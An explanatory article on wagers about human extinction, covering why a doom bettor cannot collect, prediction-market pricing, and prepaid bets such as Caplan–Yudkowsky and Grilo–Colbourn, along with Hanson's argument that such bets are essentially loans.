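# Betting on the end of the world: wagers that pay one side in advance

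## Why an ordinary bet on the end of the world fails

A bet on the end of the world is between someone who expects humanity to die out by a certain date and someone who expects it to survive. Such bets interest economists, philosophers and people who worry about artificial intelligence. Staking money on a forecast gives other people some reason to take it seriously, and the terms of the bet indicate roughly how likely the bettor thinks the forecast is. The economist Bryan Caplan and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky made such a bet in 2017, as Caplan recounts in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (2026).

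A person who bets on the end of the world cannot collect the winnings if the world ends. The economist Garett Jones raised this problem on the website Econlib in 2012, asking how people who thought the world would end that year, or who feared a future war with machines, could profit from being right.

### Stakes, odds and the probability they imply

Suppose Alice bets Ben that it will rain on Saturday. She puts down $30, he puts down $70, and the winner takes all $100. Alice gains $70 if it rains and loses $30 if it stays dry. A bookmaker would call these odds of 7 to 3 against rain.

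The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the standard terms. The stake is the total amount in the wager, here $100. The betting quotient is the amount the bettor loses if wrong, divided by the stake. Alice's betting quotient is 30/100, or 0.3.

The betting quotient matters because it marks the point at which the bet becomes worth taking. If Alice thinks the probability of rain is p, her expected gain in dollars is

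70p − 30(1 − p) = 100p − 30.

At p = 0.4 she expects to gain $10 on average, and at p = 0.2 she expects to lose $10. She breaks even at p = 0.3. Ben should accept only if he puts the chance of rain below 30%. If both accept, an onlooker can therefore infer that her estimate is above 30% and his is below it.

In 1937 the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti went further and identified a person's degree of belief with the betting quotient that person would accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the link more cautiously, because people take and refuse bets for reasons unrelated to how likely they think the event is. The entry also notes that the theory concerns gains and losses on bets that people actually place and settle. This condition is easy to overlook for a bet on rain on Saturday, because nobody would doubt that the bet will be settled.

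### The payoff table for extinction

Alice and Ben could instead bet the same amounts on human extinction. Alice, the doom side, bets that humanity will be extinct within ten years, and Ben, the survival side, bets that it will not. Doom here means an outcome in which nobody remains to pay or collect. Each keeps the money at home until the deadline, when the loser pays the winner.

| Outcome at the deadline | Doom side, on paper | Doom side, in practice | Survival side, in practice |
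|---|---|---|---|
| Doom | +$70 | $0 | $0 |
| The world survives | −$30 | −$30 | +$30 |

Only the +$70 could have attracted Alice to the bet, and she can never receive it. *Loans are bets on doom*, a short post on how these wagers work, makes the same point with a simpler bet of $100 each way, in which the person betting on doom can lose $100 but can never collect any winnings.

Because Alice can't collect the $70 if the world ends, her expected gain is −30(1 − p). If she is 99% sure of doom, the bet is worth $69 to her on paper, but in practice she has a 99% chance of gaining nothing and a 1% chance of losing $30, an average loss of 30 cents. Her expected loss falls to zero only if she is completely certain, and even then she gains nothing by betting. Better odds don't help, since Ben could promise a million dollars instead of $70 and the table entry for her payoff if the world ends would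 still be zero.

Alice also cannot learn what Ben believes from his willingness to bet. His expected gain is 30(1 − p), which is positive at every probability of doom short of certainty, so he would accept the bet whether he thought doom very unlikely or very likely. Asking both parties to give their stakes to a third person at the start would make the bet worse for Alice, who would lose the use of her $30 during what she expects to be her last years.

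An old Wall Street story illustrates the same asymmetry. In *Cashin on the Cuban Missile Crisis / North Korea* (2017), the trader Art Cashin remembers the day in 1962 when a rumor spread that Russian missiles were in the air. Cashin, then 18, tried to sell and failed. An older trader in a nearby saloon told him that he should have bought, because if the rumor was true, everyone would be dead and the trade would never clear. The advice is sound only if the two possible outcomes are a false alarm and the death of everyone involved. A war that destroyed several cities but left the stock exchange running would have ruined the buyer.

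### A contract that pays a dollar on extinction

Prediction markets turn bets into contracts that strangers can trade. In the simplest type, which *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004) calls "winner-take-all", the buyer pays some price and receives $1 if and only if a specific event occurs. On sites such as Polymarket and Kalshi, a Yes share pays 100 cents if the event happens and a No share pays 100 cents if it does not. The thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) explains why people read a price of X cents as a probability of X%. Traders who think the event is more likely than the price implies can expect to profit by buying Yes, which pushes the price up, while traders who think it is less likely push the price down.

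This mechanism fails for a Yes share on extinction. A trader who owns one Yes share and one No share receives $1 in every outcome in which anyone can pay her. A trader who owns only the No share receives $1 in the same outcomes. The Yes share therefore pays nothing, whether the chance of extinction is one in a million or nine in ten. In *Refuge Markets*, the economist Robin Hanson calls this an "obvious problem" with using speculative markets to forecast the end of the world.

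The share could still trade above zero. Someone might buy it at 5 cents, hoping to sell it at 10 after a frightening week of news. That buyer is betting on the mood of later buyers, who can't collect on the share either, and the price may have no relation to the danger.

Manifold, a site where people trade a play currency called mana, has hosted many questions of the form "Will AI wipe out humanity by 2040?" In *Scrooge McDuck's Shortform*, Scrooge McDuck, a pseudonymous user who creates markets there, considers their prices uninformative and compares them to opinion polls, because the holders of Yes cannot win any mana while they are alive. An opinion poll can still be somewhat useful, but it lacks the financial pressure that would correct a mistaken price.

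*Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, offers a guess as to why Polymarket and Kalshi had no such question: everyone could buy No for a guaranteed profit. The essay also shows how extinction can distort the price of contracts on other events. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a die shows 4, 5 or 6, but a roll of 1 cancels the bet and returns the buyer's money. Three of the five rolls that count are winners, so the contract is worth 60 cents, although the chance of a 4, 5 or 6 is only 50%. Extinction has the same effect as the roll of 1, so traders who understood this would price any event at its probability given that the world survives.

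For contracts that run only a few months, the distortion is small. The essay's example is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2025, which would have slowed the production of AI chips. If the chance of doom that year was 3%, but only 0.2% with an invasion, a 9-cent contract should have cost about 9.27 cents. The essay concedes that treating extinction as a refund is a simplification, since nobody gets the money back.

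### Three outcomes, and disasters that leave survivors

So far this section has considered two outcomes, but anyone writing an actual bet has to allow for three. The world may end in doom, it may survive with people who still earn, owe and spend, or it may survive but with money hardly mattering, perhaps because machines supply whatever anyone wants. *Loans are bets on doom* counts the third outcome as doom because money has no use in either. *Bets on an Extreme Future* adds extreme dystopia to the futures in which savings lose their meaning, and also allows for a transformed world in which old money keeps its value.

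Treating abundance and doom as one outcome is convenient for some calculations, but a bet would settle differently in each. After extinction there is nobody to pay, while in a world of abundance the loser can pay but the money does the winner little good. Who wins in that world depends on the wording of the bet. Under the terms that Caplan quotes, the world has not ended if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth", so the survival side would win even if nobody needed money any more.

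Ordinary financial contracts work well for most disasters, which fall far short of extinction. Governments and insurers protect themselves against losses from hurricanes and earthquakes by issuing catastrophe bonds. As Morningstar explains, investors put up the principal and get it back with interest if no qualifying disaster occurs during the bond's term. If one does occur, they can lose much of the principal.

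Jamaica had a bond of this type, worth $150 million, when Hurricane Melissa struck on October 28, 2025. According to *Record $24.7B ILS Issuance Drives 2025 Market Growth* (2026), the storm did nearly $9 billion of damage, and air pressure readings met the conditions for paying out the full principal. The World Bank announced the payout on November 7. The process depended on weather instruments, a bank with the money, and a government able to receive it, all of which survived the storm. Investors are comfortable with the arrangement. Artemis (2026) counted almost $17.7 billion of new catastrophe bonds in the main category open to large investors in the first half of 2026, a record.

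The contracts get steadily less reliable as the disaster gets worse, from a hurricane up to extinction. Prediction markets have listed questions on nuclear detonations and new pandemics, and most people would live through most versions of those events. An Australian reader of *Prediction markets have an anthropic bias to deal with* was tempted to bet on nuclear war, expecting Australia's government to keep functioning better than most, but hesitated because the winnings would come in US dollars. Even a catastrophe that ends in extinction may unfold slowly. *Futarchy, xrisks and near misses* gives the example of a nuclear winter that sets off one failure after another, and notes that markets would probably, but not necessarily, collapse afterward. A bet on such a disaster can work if it pays at an early, observable stage, while courts and banks still function, but a bet that pays only on extinction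 has no such stage. One reader of Jones's post, looking for insurance against the end of the world, concluded that some bad futures can't be insured against.

### Interest and the value of a later payment

The guaranteed profit on a No share also takes a long time to arrive. Scrooge McDuck notes that this wait puts off even the holders of No, who can earn better yearly returns elsewhere. How much the wait matters depends on how lenders compare money now with money later.

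The nominal interest rate is the percentage by which a sum of money grows. The real interest rate, r, is the percentage by which its purchasing power grows, after accounting for inflation. The San Francisco Fed's *What is the difference between the real interest rate and the nominal interest rate?* (2003) uses the example of a $100 loan at 8%. After a year the lender gets back $108, but if prices have risen by 5%, the lender's purchasing power has grown by only about 3%.

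Investors can observe both rates because the US Treasury sells some bonds whose principal rises with inflation and others whose principal stays fixed. In early December 2026, ten-year Treasury bonds had a nominal yield of 5.07% and a real yield of 2.91%, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026).

Interest makes a later payment worth less than the same payment today, even after adjusting for inflation. The National Academies give two reasons: a person who has the dollar now can invest it and buy more later, and most people would rather consume sooner than later in any case. The present value of a payment is the sum today that would grow into it by the due date. For a payment of F dollars in T years, with F measured in today's purchasing power, the formula is

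present value = F / (1 + r)^T.

At a real rate of 2.91%, a promise of $100 in ten years has a present value of about $75. In May 2026, the real rate was 2.04%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* (2026), so the same promise was worth about $82.

Suppose the No share pays $1 if humanity still exists in fourteen years, on a site that pays no interest on the money it holds. The nominal interest rate is the right one to use because the payment is a fixed number of dollars. Money growing at 5.07% a year doubles in fourteen years, so even a trader who sees no risk of extinction should pay at most 50 cents for the share. If No costs 70 cents and Yes costs 30, that trader will buy a Treasury bond instead. An onlooker would read the 30-cent price as a 30% chance of extinction, though none of the traders need believe that.

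Payment in advance gets around the doom side's inability to collect if the world ends. The survival side pays the doom side at the start, while both are alive. If the world survives to the deadline, the doom side pays back a larger sum.

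## How payment in advance works, and the bets made with it

Suppose Ben pays Alice $100 today, and she promises to pay him $200 in ten years if humanity still exists. This is a prepaid bet, and the $100 is the advance. The repayment multiple, R, is the inflation-adjusted repayment divided by the advance, which is 2 here.

| Outcome at the deadline | Doom side | Survival side |
|---|---|---|
| Doom | +$100, received ten years earlier | −$100, paid ten years earlier |
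| The world survives | −$100 overall | +$100 overall |

These amounts don't account for interest. Alice can now gain from being right, because she has the $100 for ten years and never repays it if the world ends. Ben, who risked nothing in the ordinary bet, now gives up $100 during what might be his last ten years.

### Two early proposals

Yudkowsky described a version of this idea in August 2007, after seeing another online poll about when machines far more intelligent than people would transform the world, an event called the Singularity. He thought the poll worthless and a prediction market possibly a little better, but a market can't pay out on an event that destroys it. So he suggested betting that by a certain date, trades would no longer settle or the thing staked would have become worthless.

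In his example, one person thinks gold will become worthless in 2020, and another thinks this will not happen until 2030. From 2010 to 2020, the second person pays the first an ounce of gold a year. If gold still has value in 2020, the first person pays back two ounces a year until 2030.

If gold becomes worthless in 2020, the person who predicted it is ten ounces ahead. If it keeps its value until 2030, the same person has received ten ounces and paid out twenty. If it becomes worthless in 2025, they have paid back ten ounces and break even. The size of the loss therefore depends on how far off the prediction was. The later bets all drop this feature. Each has a single condition for repayment, so someone who predicts the end of the world by 2029 loses the same amount whether it comes in 2031 or centuries later.

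In Yudkowsky's scheme, the person paid in advance returns two ounces of gold for each ounce received ten years earlier, which is about 7.2% a year measured in gold. He hoped that many people trading such contracts would produce an estimated date for the end of the world. Robin Hanson objected that the market would only reproduce ordinary interest rates, and Yudkowsky accepted the objection.

Either extinction or abundance could make gold worthless, so a bet that it will become worthless also doesn't show which one the bettor expects. Yudkowsky knew this and proposed asking the participants why they had bet that way. He also saw that a bet running to 2080 would have to bind the bettors' estates, since a 50-year-old who signed it would probably not live to settle it.

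Garett Jones proposed a simpler arrangement on Econlib in 2012, with one payment in each direction. Someone who is reasonably sure that US Treasury bonds will be worthless in twelve years borrows $1 today from someone who disagrees. If the bonds are worthless by then, the borrower keeps the $1. If not, the borrower repays it with a normal return and a little extra. Jones guessed that repaying $2 would be enough if the borrower pledged collateral, which is property the lender could take in place of cash, and that $4 might be needed otherwise.

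Jones called this an "uninsurance policy". An ordinary insurer collects premiums and pays out after a disaster. In Jones's contract, the side betting on doom also collects its premium at the start but pays out only if things turn out fine. He pointed out that insurers already write policies on happy events, such as a golfer hitting a hole in one.

Over twelve years, repaying $2 for every $1 gives a return of 5.9% a year, and repaying $4 gives about 12%. The difference is Jones's rough allowance for the chance that the doom side doesn't pay. He considered that risk the hard part of the deal and thought a person could write such policies up to about their net worth.

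When a reader asked how the plan compared with Yudkowsky's, the essayist Gwern replied that the two were much the same and that the idea might be old folklore among economists. Both depend on an asset losing its value, gold in one case and Treasury bonds in the other, and neither requires anyone to decide whether the world has ended. The people who later made actual bets defined the end of the world instead, which made their terms longer.

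### The terms of the Caplan–Yudkowsky bet

Yudkowsky wrote the terms, which required Caplan to pay him $100 before February 1, 2017, for the bet to take effect. Caplan sent the money through PayPal and then published the terms in January 2017. Yudkowsky owes him $200 if nonaligned AI (roughly, AI whose goals conflict with what people want) has not ended the world before January 1, 2030, GMT.

The $200 rises with the consumer price index (CPI), the US government's measure of the prices that households pay. If prices go up by 50% over the thirteen years, Yudkowsky will owe $300. If the government retires or modifies the CPI, or if the index has "gone totally bogus under the Trump administration", the two men will agree on another index or ask a third party. The general aim is for Caplan to get back twice what he paid, after inflation.

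The main test is whether biological humans are still living on the surface of the Earth. Caplan would win even if an AI had killed almost everyone and left a few thousand people alive in a reserve while it took over the rest of the solar system.

Yudkowsky would hardly call that a good outcome. He wrote that what he cares about is the "cosmic endowment", the resources of the wider universe that humanity could one day use. But he thought Caplan was predicting that people would survive, and he accepted survival as the test for the bet.

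The endowment matters only if no biological humans remain on the surface. The world then counts as ended by nonaligned AI if artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human abilities or better, has escaped human control and is diverting most of the endowment's resources to things of little humane value. If everyone had instead chosen to become an upload, a mind copied from a brain into a computer, and the uploads were using the universe well, Yudkowsky would presumably still lose, even though no biological humans remained. If the case was unclear, a third party acceptable to both men would decide, based mainly on what had become of the endowment.

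Under another clause, Caplan wins if a particular person controlled the AI, wanted to end the world in a specific way, and succeeded. He doesn't win if someone who thought AGI was a great idea built one and released it, which Yudkowsky said would not surprise him.

He also ruled out some philosophical excuses for not paying, such as the possibility that people are living in a computer simulation or that an AGI is deceiving them about the state of the world. If people still seem to be running around in 2030 and there is no definite sign of AGI, the world has survived for the purposes of the bet.

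If Caplan dies before 2030, the money goes to whoever has the most credible claim to be his heir. If Yudkowsky dies, his main heir takes on the debt, provided the inheritance was worth more than $200. Ted Sanders, a reader of the announcement, thought the value of the bet depended most on whether both men or their estates would remember it in 2030 and bother to settle.

Finally, Caplan had to mention in his announcement that Yudkowsky strongly prefers that the world not be destroyed and was trying to exploit Caplan's record of winning bets to help prevent it.

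Much of this wording can't affect what anyone receives. Caplan remarked that he would have been happy to bet at the same odds on the end of the world from any cause, since he can't collect if the world ends. If an asteroid kills everyone in 2028, Caplan wins under the terms because AI wasn't responsible, but Yudkowsky won't be alive to pay him. The same is true if a madman destroys the world with an obedient AI.

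Whether AI was the cause could affect a payment only if someone could still pay when no biological humans lived on the Earth's surface. Uploaded minds or people in an underground shelter might be able to. Otherwise, naming AI as the cause only records what Yudkowsky was worried about.

### Two older bets

Yudkowsky had already made two bets of this kind with users of internet forums. The first began in 2008, when a commenter who called himself Unknown predicted that someone would build a superintelligent AI without paying attention to "Friendliness", and that the world would not end. "Friendliness" was Yudkowsky's word for designing an AI so that its goals are good for humanity. Yudkowsky asked whether Unknown expected money to be worth anything in that situation. If so, Yudkowsky would take $10 from him now and pay him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if the prediction came true.

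Unknown mailed him the $10 and a way to prove later that he had sent it. The bet is listed in the LessWrong forum's *bets registry* under "Bets decided eventually". Nine years later, a reader commenting on Caplan's announcement as entirelyuseless reported having made the bet.

This bet has no deadline, and survival alone doesn't trigger the repayment. If nobody ever builds a superintelligence without Friendliness, Yudkowsky keeps the $10. The bet is therefore about whether humanity would survive such an AI, not whether or when anyone will build one.

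Yudkowsky's bet with the forum user Unknown is also much vaguer than his bet with Caplan. Another user complained that the terms did not define "superhuman" or "attention to Friendliness". Unknown answered that an AI is superhuman if everyone agrees that it is more intelligent than any living person, and that a week after its arrival would be long enough to see whether the world ended. He had suggested the week in the original discussion and took Yudkowsky's silence as agreement. He admitted that attention to Friendliness might be harder to judge, but thought that merely trying to keep an AI confined would not qualify.

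The other bet dates from 2012, after Yudkowsky remarked in passing that the Earth wouldn't last a hundred years. A user called MixedNuts offered to pay him $100 up front in return for $200, adjusted for inflation, if MixedNuts won in 2112. According to LessWrong, MixedNuts wins only if the Earth still exists in its current form, most humans are not uploads, and disease, old age, work and natural birth all still exist.

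Yudkowsky had explained that by "Earth" he meant the world as people know it, which a friendly superintelligence would also end. He can therefore win this bet if everyone dies, but also if the world changes drastically for the better, such as by ending death from old age.

The deadline is so distant that the two men discussed settling the bet after being frozen and thawed. If Yudkowsky dies, he can keep the money. If MixedNuts dies and then wins, the $200 goes to a sensible charity. Before accepting, Yudkowsky calculated that he would be paying only 0.7% interest a year, and he gave MixedNuts a chance to withdraw. MixedNuts went ahead, saying he was ignoring any argument that money is worth less later.

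### Larger sums and shorter terms

The largest of these bets is between Vasco Grilo, who donates to animal welfare, and Greg Colbourn, a supporter of PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of advanced AI. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024) gives the terms, which are modeled on the bet between Caplan and Yudkowsky. Grilo paid the €10,000 advance directly to PauseAI rather than to Colbourn.

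If Colbourn or any of his heirs is alive at the end of 2027, they owe €20,000, increased in line with US consumer prices between April 2024 and December 2027. If prices rise by 12%, for example, they will owe €22,400. They must pay Grilo, or an organization he chooses, in January 2028. Grilo leaned toward an organization, because a payment to himself would be taxed at 10%. If he is dead or otherwise unable to choose, the money goes to the last organization he named, which was The Humane League, an animal charity, when he published the terms on June 4, 2024.

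The title of Grilo's post is about AI, but payment depends only on whether a single family has a living member, which is much easier to check than whether a machine has misused the universe. This simple condition has a small drawback. If Colbourn and all his heirs died in an accident, nobody would owe anything, even though the world had survived. And if a catastrophe killed most of humanity but spared Colbourn, he would still owe the money.

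Colbourn wrote below Grilo's post that he had agreed to the end-of-2027 date to get the bet made, but would be more comfortable with five years. He was willing to bet up to $250,000, and several readers offered to bet against him, for amounts from $1,000 to six figures.

Colbourn made a smaller bet with Caplan two years later. On April 21, 2026, Caplan announced in his newsletter, *Bet On It*, that Colbourn had accepted the same terms as Yudkowsky. Caplan had paid him $250, and Colbourn will repay $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world hasn't ended by January 1, 2030. Caplan added that in the nine years since his bet with Yudkowsky, nobody else had tried to make the same bet with him.

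People have also used payment in advance to bet on the arrival of AGI instead of the end of the world. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, received $1,000 from another forum user and will pay back $1,100, adjusted for inflation, if there is no AGI in 2030. Both bettors may well be alive to settle the bet, but Kokotajlo expects money to be of little use to him by the time he could win.

An arbiter, Ramana Kumar, will decide in 2030 whether there is convincing evidence of a working AGI. The bettors gave him guidelines, such as that the system should be able to match any human in virtually every relevant field and solve hard unsolved problems in mathematics. They described the list as a moving goalpost that only Kumar may move. Repaying 10% more than the advance after five to ten years amounts to between 1% and 2% interest a year.

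Kokotajlo has also mentioned a $1,000 bet with the researcher Tobias Baumann, made around 2020 and ending in 2030. He did not say what event it depends on, who paid first or how much the loser owes, so it can't be compared with the others.

### What the survival side earns

In the bets between Yudkowsky and Caplan, Yudkowsky and MixedNuts, Colbourn and Grilo, and Colbourn and Caplan, the repayment is always double the advance. Two is a convenient number, but it is a very different price over four years than over a hundred. If the term is T years, the yearly real return to the survival side is

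R^(1/T) − 1.

With R = 2 and T = 13, as in the 2017 bet, the annual rate is about 5.5%, the figure Caplan gave. Colbourn's bet has the same R but a term of 3.7 years, so the rate is nearly 21%. He is paying almost four times as much per year as Yudkowsky for the use of the money.

The table also includes a promised gift that works much like a prepaid bet, which bruce (2025) described in *Legal template for conditional gift deed as an alternative to wagers*. Colbourn's side of the gift is due in two parts, so its yearly return is the interest rate at which the present values of the two parts add up to the advance.

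| Survival side and doom side | Advance | Repayment, before adding inflation | Term | Yearly real return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown and Yudkowsky, 2008 | $10 | $1,000 | No deadline | Depends on the date |
| MixedNuts and Yudkowsky, 2012 | $100 | $200 | 100 years | 0.7% |
| Caplan and Yudkowsky, 2017 | $100 | $200 | 13 years | 5.5% |
| Grilo and Colbourn, 2024 | €10,000 | €20,000 | 3.67 years | 21% |
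| bruce and Colbourn, 2025 (gift deed) | $5,000 | $3,125, then $4,375 | 1.3 and 2.8 years | 21% |
| Caplan and Colbourn, 2026 | $250 | $500 | 3.7 years | 21% |

The 2008 bet has the highest multiple, at 100, but its annual return falls with every year. Unknown would have earned about 23% a year if Yudkowsky had to pay in 2030, and less than 10% a year if he had to pay in 2058.

All of these returns depend on the world surviving and the doom side paying in full. Grilo calculated how much of the repayment he had to expect for the bet to beat his usual investment. He keeps his savings in a fund that tracks global stocks, which have returned about 5% a year after inflation since 1900. At that rate, €10,000 grows to about €12,000 over 3.67 years, which is 60% of the €20,000 that Colbourn promised. Grilo would therefore come out ahead on average if he expected to receive more than 60% of the repayment,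 and he expected 90%.

Another reason the 21% in Grilo's row is approximate is that the debt is in euros but rises with American prices. If prices rise faster in the United States than in the countries where he spends or donates the money, he will earn somewhat more, unless the exchange rate offsets the difference.

As of December 2026, none of the bets in the table has been settled. The first installment under the gift deed was due in July 2026, and neither party seems to have reported publicly whether Colbourn paid it. The second is due in January 2028, the same month as his payment to Grilo. Both of Caplan's bets run until January 1, 2030.

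## Is it a bet or a loan?

A prepaid bet moves money in the same way as a loan, which makes it hard to learn about doom from these bets. If Caplan has just lent Yudkowsky $100, the terms may depend on interest rates and hardly at all on what either man expects to happen to the world.

### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson raised this problem in August 2007, in a comment on Yudkowsky's proposal to bet in gold. He expected such bets only to reproduce ordinary interest rates. He pointed out that an interest rate combines people's preferences about when to have things with their beliefs about whether they will have to keep their promises to pay. He thought the two would be very hard to separate.

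Yudkowsky at first tried to save the idea by suggesting that traders who had thought about the Singularity might settle on a different interest rate from everyone else. Hanson replied that he would like markets that showed very long-term interest rates more clearly, but that nobody could make the traders think about a particular topic. He said they would think about whatever seemed most useful for estimating the price.

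Yudkowsky also preferred a bet for a moral reason. He felt it would be wrong to borrow from a banker while privately expecting never to repay, whereas in an open bet both people know why the borrower chose the date. Another reader saw nothing wrong with the ordinary loan, and argued that a bank expecting prices to fall would not warn its mortgage customers.

Yudkowsky later gave up the argument. In *Betting on bad futures*, a forum discussion of Garett Jones's 2012 proposal, he wrote that he should have just said "Oops" when Hanson "kinda killed" the idea. Another participant concluded that people bet on the world ending soon by borrowing money and against it by lending.

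### The doom side's break-even probability

Some algebra makes Hanson's point more precise. Suppose the doom side receives an advance of $1 and repays $R after T years if the world survives. Let p be the probability that the doom side gives to doom within those T years. Let r be the yearly rate at which the doom side would trade present money for future money if it were certain that the world would survive. If r is 5%, for example, it would then be equally happy with $100 today or $105 in a year.

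In today's money, the repayment costs the doom side R / (1 + r)^T, and the chance of having to make it is 1 − p. The expected gain on each dollar of the advance is therefore

1 − (1 − p) × R / (1 + r)^T.

Setting this to zero and solving for p gives the break-even probability:

p* = 1 − (1 + r)^T / R.

A doom side that cares only about the money, and whose only alternative is to do nothing, should accept if p is higher than p*. In the 2017 bet, R is 2 and T is 13. If Yudkowsky's r was 2%, (1.02)^13 is about 1.29. Dividing by 2 gives about 0.65, and subtracting that from 1 gives a break-even probability of about 35%.

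The answer depends heavily on r. The table also includes a term of 3.7 years, roughly the length of Colbourn's bets with Grilo and Caplan.

| Doom side's r | Break-even probability over 13 years | Break-even probability over 3.7 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 47% | 49% |
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 10% | Below zero | 29% |

Yudkowsky's acceptance would make sense if he was patient and thought doom about as likely as not, or if he was somewhat impatient and thought doom had a 10% chance. This illustrates Hanson's difficulty, because an onlooker knows R and T but not how patient Yudkowsky was or how likely he thought doom was.

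Once r reaches about 5.5%, the break-even probability for the 2017 bet falls to zero. A person whose r is 10% would take $100 now and repay $200 in thirteen years even if they were sure the world would survive. The essay *You can't really bet on doom* gives this as a reason that accepting the bet is a weak signal, since some people care much less about the future than the present and others are bad at saving.

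The rate matters less over a shorter term because interest has less time to build up. Raising r from 0.5% to 5% lowers the break-even probability by 41 percentage points for a thirteen-year bet, but by only 9 for a 3.7-year bet. If impatience were the only complication, Colbourn's bets would be much better evidence of his beliefs than the 2017 bet is of Yudkowsky's.

### Why the probability can cancel out

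The break-even formula compares the bet with doing nothing. But a person who wants money now may also be able to borrow it from a bank, and the loan, like the bet, would not be repaid if the world ended first.

Suppose the doom side can borrow at a real rate of b, with nothing to pay until year T. On a loan of $1, they will owe (1 + b)^T if the world survives. The expected gain from the loan is

1 − (1 − p) × (1 + b)^T / (1 + r)^T.

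Subtracting this from the expected gain on the bet shows how much better the bet is:

(1 − p) × [(1 + b)^T − R] / (1 + r)^T.

The probability of doom affects the size of this difference but not its sign. The bet is cheaper than the loan if R is less than (1 + b)^T, and more expensive if R is greater. Someone who puts the chance of doom at 90% should therefore make the same choice as someone who puts it at 1%. (If p is exactly 1, both are free.) The personal rate r doesn't affect the choice either.

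The same thing happens on the survival side, because savings in a bank or the stock market are also worthless after doom. Grilo valued Colbourn's promise at €18,000, after allowing for the risk that Colbourn might not pay in full, compared with about €12,000 from his stock fund. He put the chance of extinction at about one in ten million a year. If he had put it at 50% by the deadline, the expected value of the promise would have fallen to €9,000 and that of the fund to €6,000, so the bet would still have been worth one and a half times as much as the fund.

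Two people can make a prepaid bet even if they agree on the chance of doom. Suppose Alice and Ben both think there is a 1% chance that the world will end in the next ten years. Alice's bank would charge her 9% a year after inflation, while Ben's savings earn 3%. If Ben gives Alice $100 now and she repays $200 in ten years, she pays about 7.2% a year. That is less than her bank would charge and more than Ben's savings would earn.

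Two people can disagree sharply about the chance of doom and still find no terms that benefit them both. Suppose Alice thinks doom has a 90% chance and Ben thinks it has almost none, but each can borrow or save as much as they like at 5% a year. If Ben advances Alice $100, she won't promise to repay more than $163 in ten years, because she could get the same loan from a bank for that amount. Ben won't accept less than $163, because his $100 would grow to that much in savings.

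Their beliefs still matter for other decisions. Alice has a good reason to borrow more in total, and if Ben came to share her fears, he might save less and spend more. But p doesn't help either of them decide whether to deal with the other or with a bank.

Daniel Kokotajlo reasoned similarly in *How can I bet on short timelines*. He expected money to be useless to him after a "point of no return", when it would be too late to prevent an AI disaster. He concluded that a low-interest loan was better than any bet, even one that paid him in advance. When a reader suggested that he take $100 and pay back $1,000 in 2035, Kokotajlo answered that with a loan he might owe only about $130.

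On a $100 advance, repaying $1,000 after fifteen years costs nearly 17% a year, and repaying $130 costs less than 2%. Kokotajlo was clearly right to prefer a loan to a bet that costs nearly 17% a year. But his claim that a loan is better whatever odds the other person offers is too strong. The bet is the better deal if the survival side asks for less than a bank would, and few people can borrow for fifteen years at under 2%.

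### Sumner's mortgage and the balloon loan

In a comment on Caplan's announcement, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, and whether he would have to pay back his mortgage if the world ended. He suggested that the bet put two prominent intellectuals on record in a way that people would notice, and thought that without this publicity it was just a loan.

He was right about the payments. A forum member called Jason, advising Grilo and Colbourn on how to set up their bet, argued that every contract already has an unwritten term excusing people from their obligations if humanity goes extinct. If Caplan and Yudkowsky deleted the words about the end of the world and agreed only that Yudkowsky would owe $200 in 2030, extinction would still cancel the debt.

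An ordinary mortgage differs from a prepaid bet in its timing. The borrower makes payments throughout the term, so someone who expects the world to end late in the term will have paid back most of the money by then. *Loans are bets on doom* therefore compares the prepaid bet to a balloon loan, in which the borrower leaves a large payment until the end. In the version closest to the bet, the borrower pays nothing before then, but many real balloon loans require interest payments along the way and leave only the original sum until the end.

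Suppose Alice borrows $100 for ten years at 7.18%. With a balloon loan, she pays nothing until the end, when she owes $200. With equal yearly payments, she pays about $14.35 a year, or $144 in all. If the world ends just after the seventh payment, she has paid back about $100 under the yearly plan but nothing under the balloon loan. Deferring the payments is therefore worth a lot to someone who expects the world to end, even at the same interest rate.

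Lenders dislike the arrangement for a related reason. If a borrower with a normal loan stops paying halfway through, the lender has already received some of the money, but with a fully deferred loan the lender has received nothing. According to *Loans are bets on doom*, most balloon loans are therefore mortgages on land, and fewer banks have offered them since 2008, when they contributed to the financial crisis. The post tentatively suggests that people who expect the world to end soon should look for a mortgage that defers as much of the payment as possible.

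Whether a contract is a bet or a loan may also matter to a court. Jason suggested that Colbourn sign a plain promissory note backed by a mortgage on his house, with one payment due after five years. A court might refuse to enforce the agreement if it were treated as gambling. If it were treated as a mortgage, it might break rules on how lenders must draw up such contracts or how much interest they may charge. Jason recommended that both men get legal advice where Colbourn lived.

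The probability of doom cancels out only if the loan and the bet fall due in the same outcomes. This isn't true of Yudkowsky's two older bets. He owes Unknown $1,000 only if someone builds a superintelligence without Friendliness and the world survives. A bank loan would also fall due if nobody ever built a superintelligence. He owes MixedNuts nothing if medicine abolishes death from old age before 2112, but a bank that still existed in that world could demand repayment. Yudkowsky's beliefs about the future therefore affect whether he should prefer either bet to a loan.

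### Caplan's 5.5%

Caplan described the 2017 bet as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5% a year. At that rate, he could have doubled his $100 by 2030 without the bet. He thought such high rates were very unlikely, though still far more likely than the end of the world.

This is how a survival side should reason if the alternative is to save the money. The comparison doesn't depend on Caplan's belief that doom is absurd. If he had thought doom had a 30% chance, he would have had the same reason to choose the bet over a bond, because neither would pay him after doom.

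The word "stay" is slightly misleading, since the bet would be a bad investment only if rates averaged more than 5.5% over the whole thirteen years, and one year above that would not be enough. Investors showed little sign of expecting such a high average. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, who compared AI forecasts with interest rates, described 30- to 50-year real rates as low.

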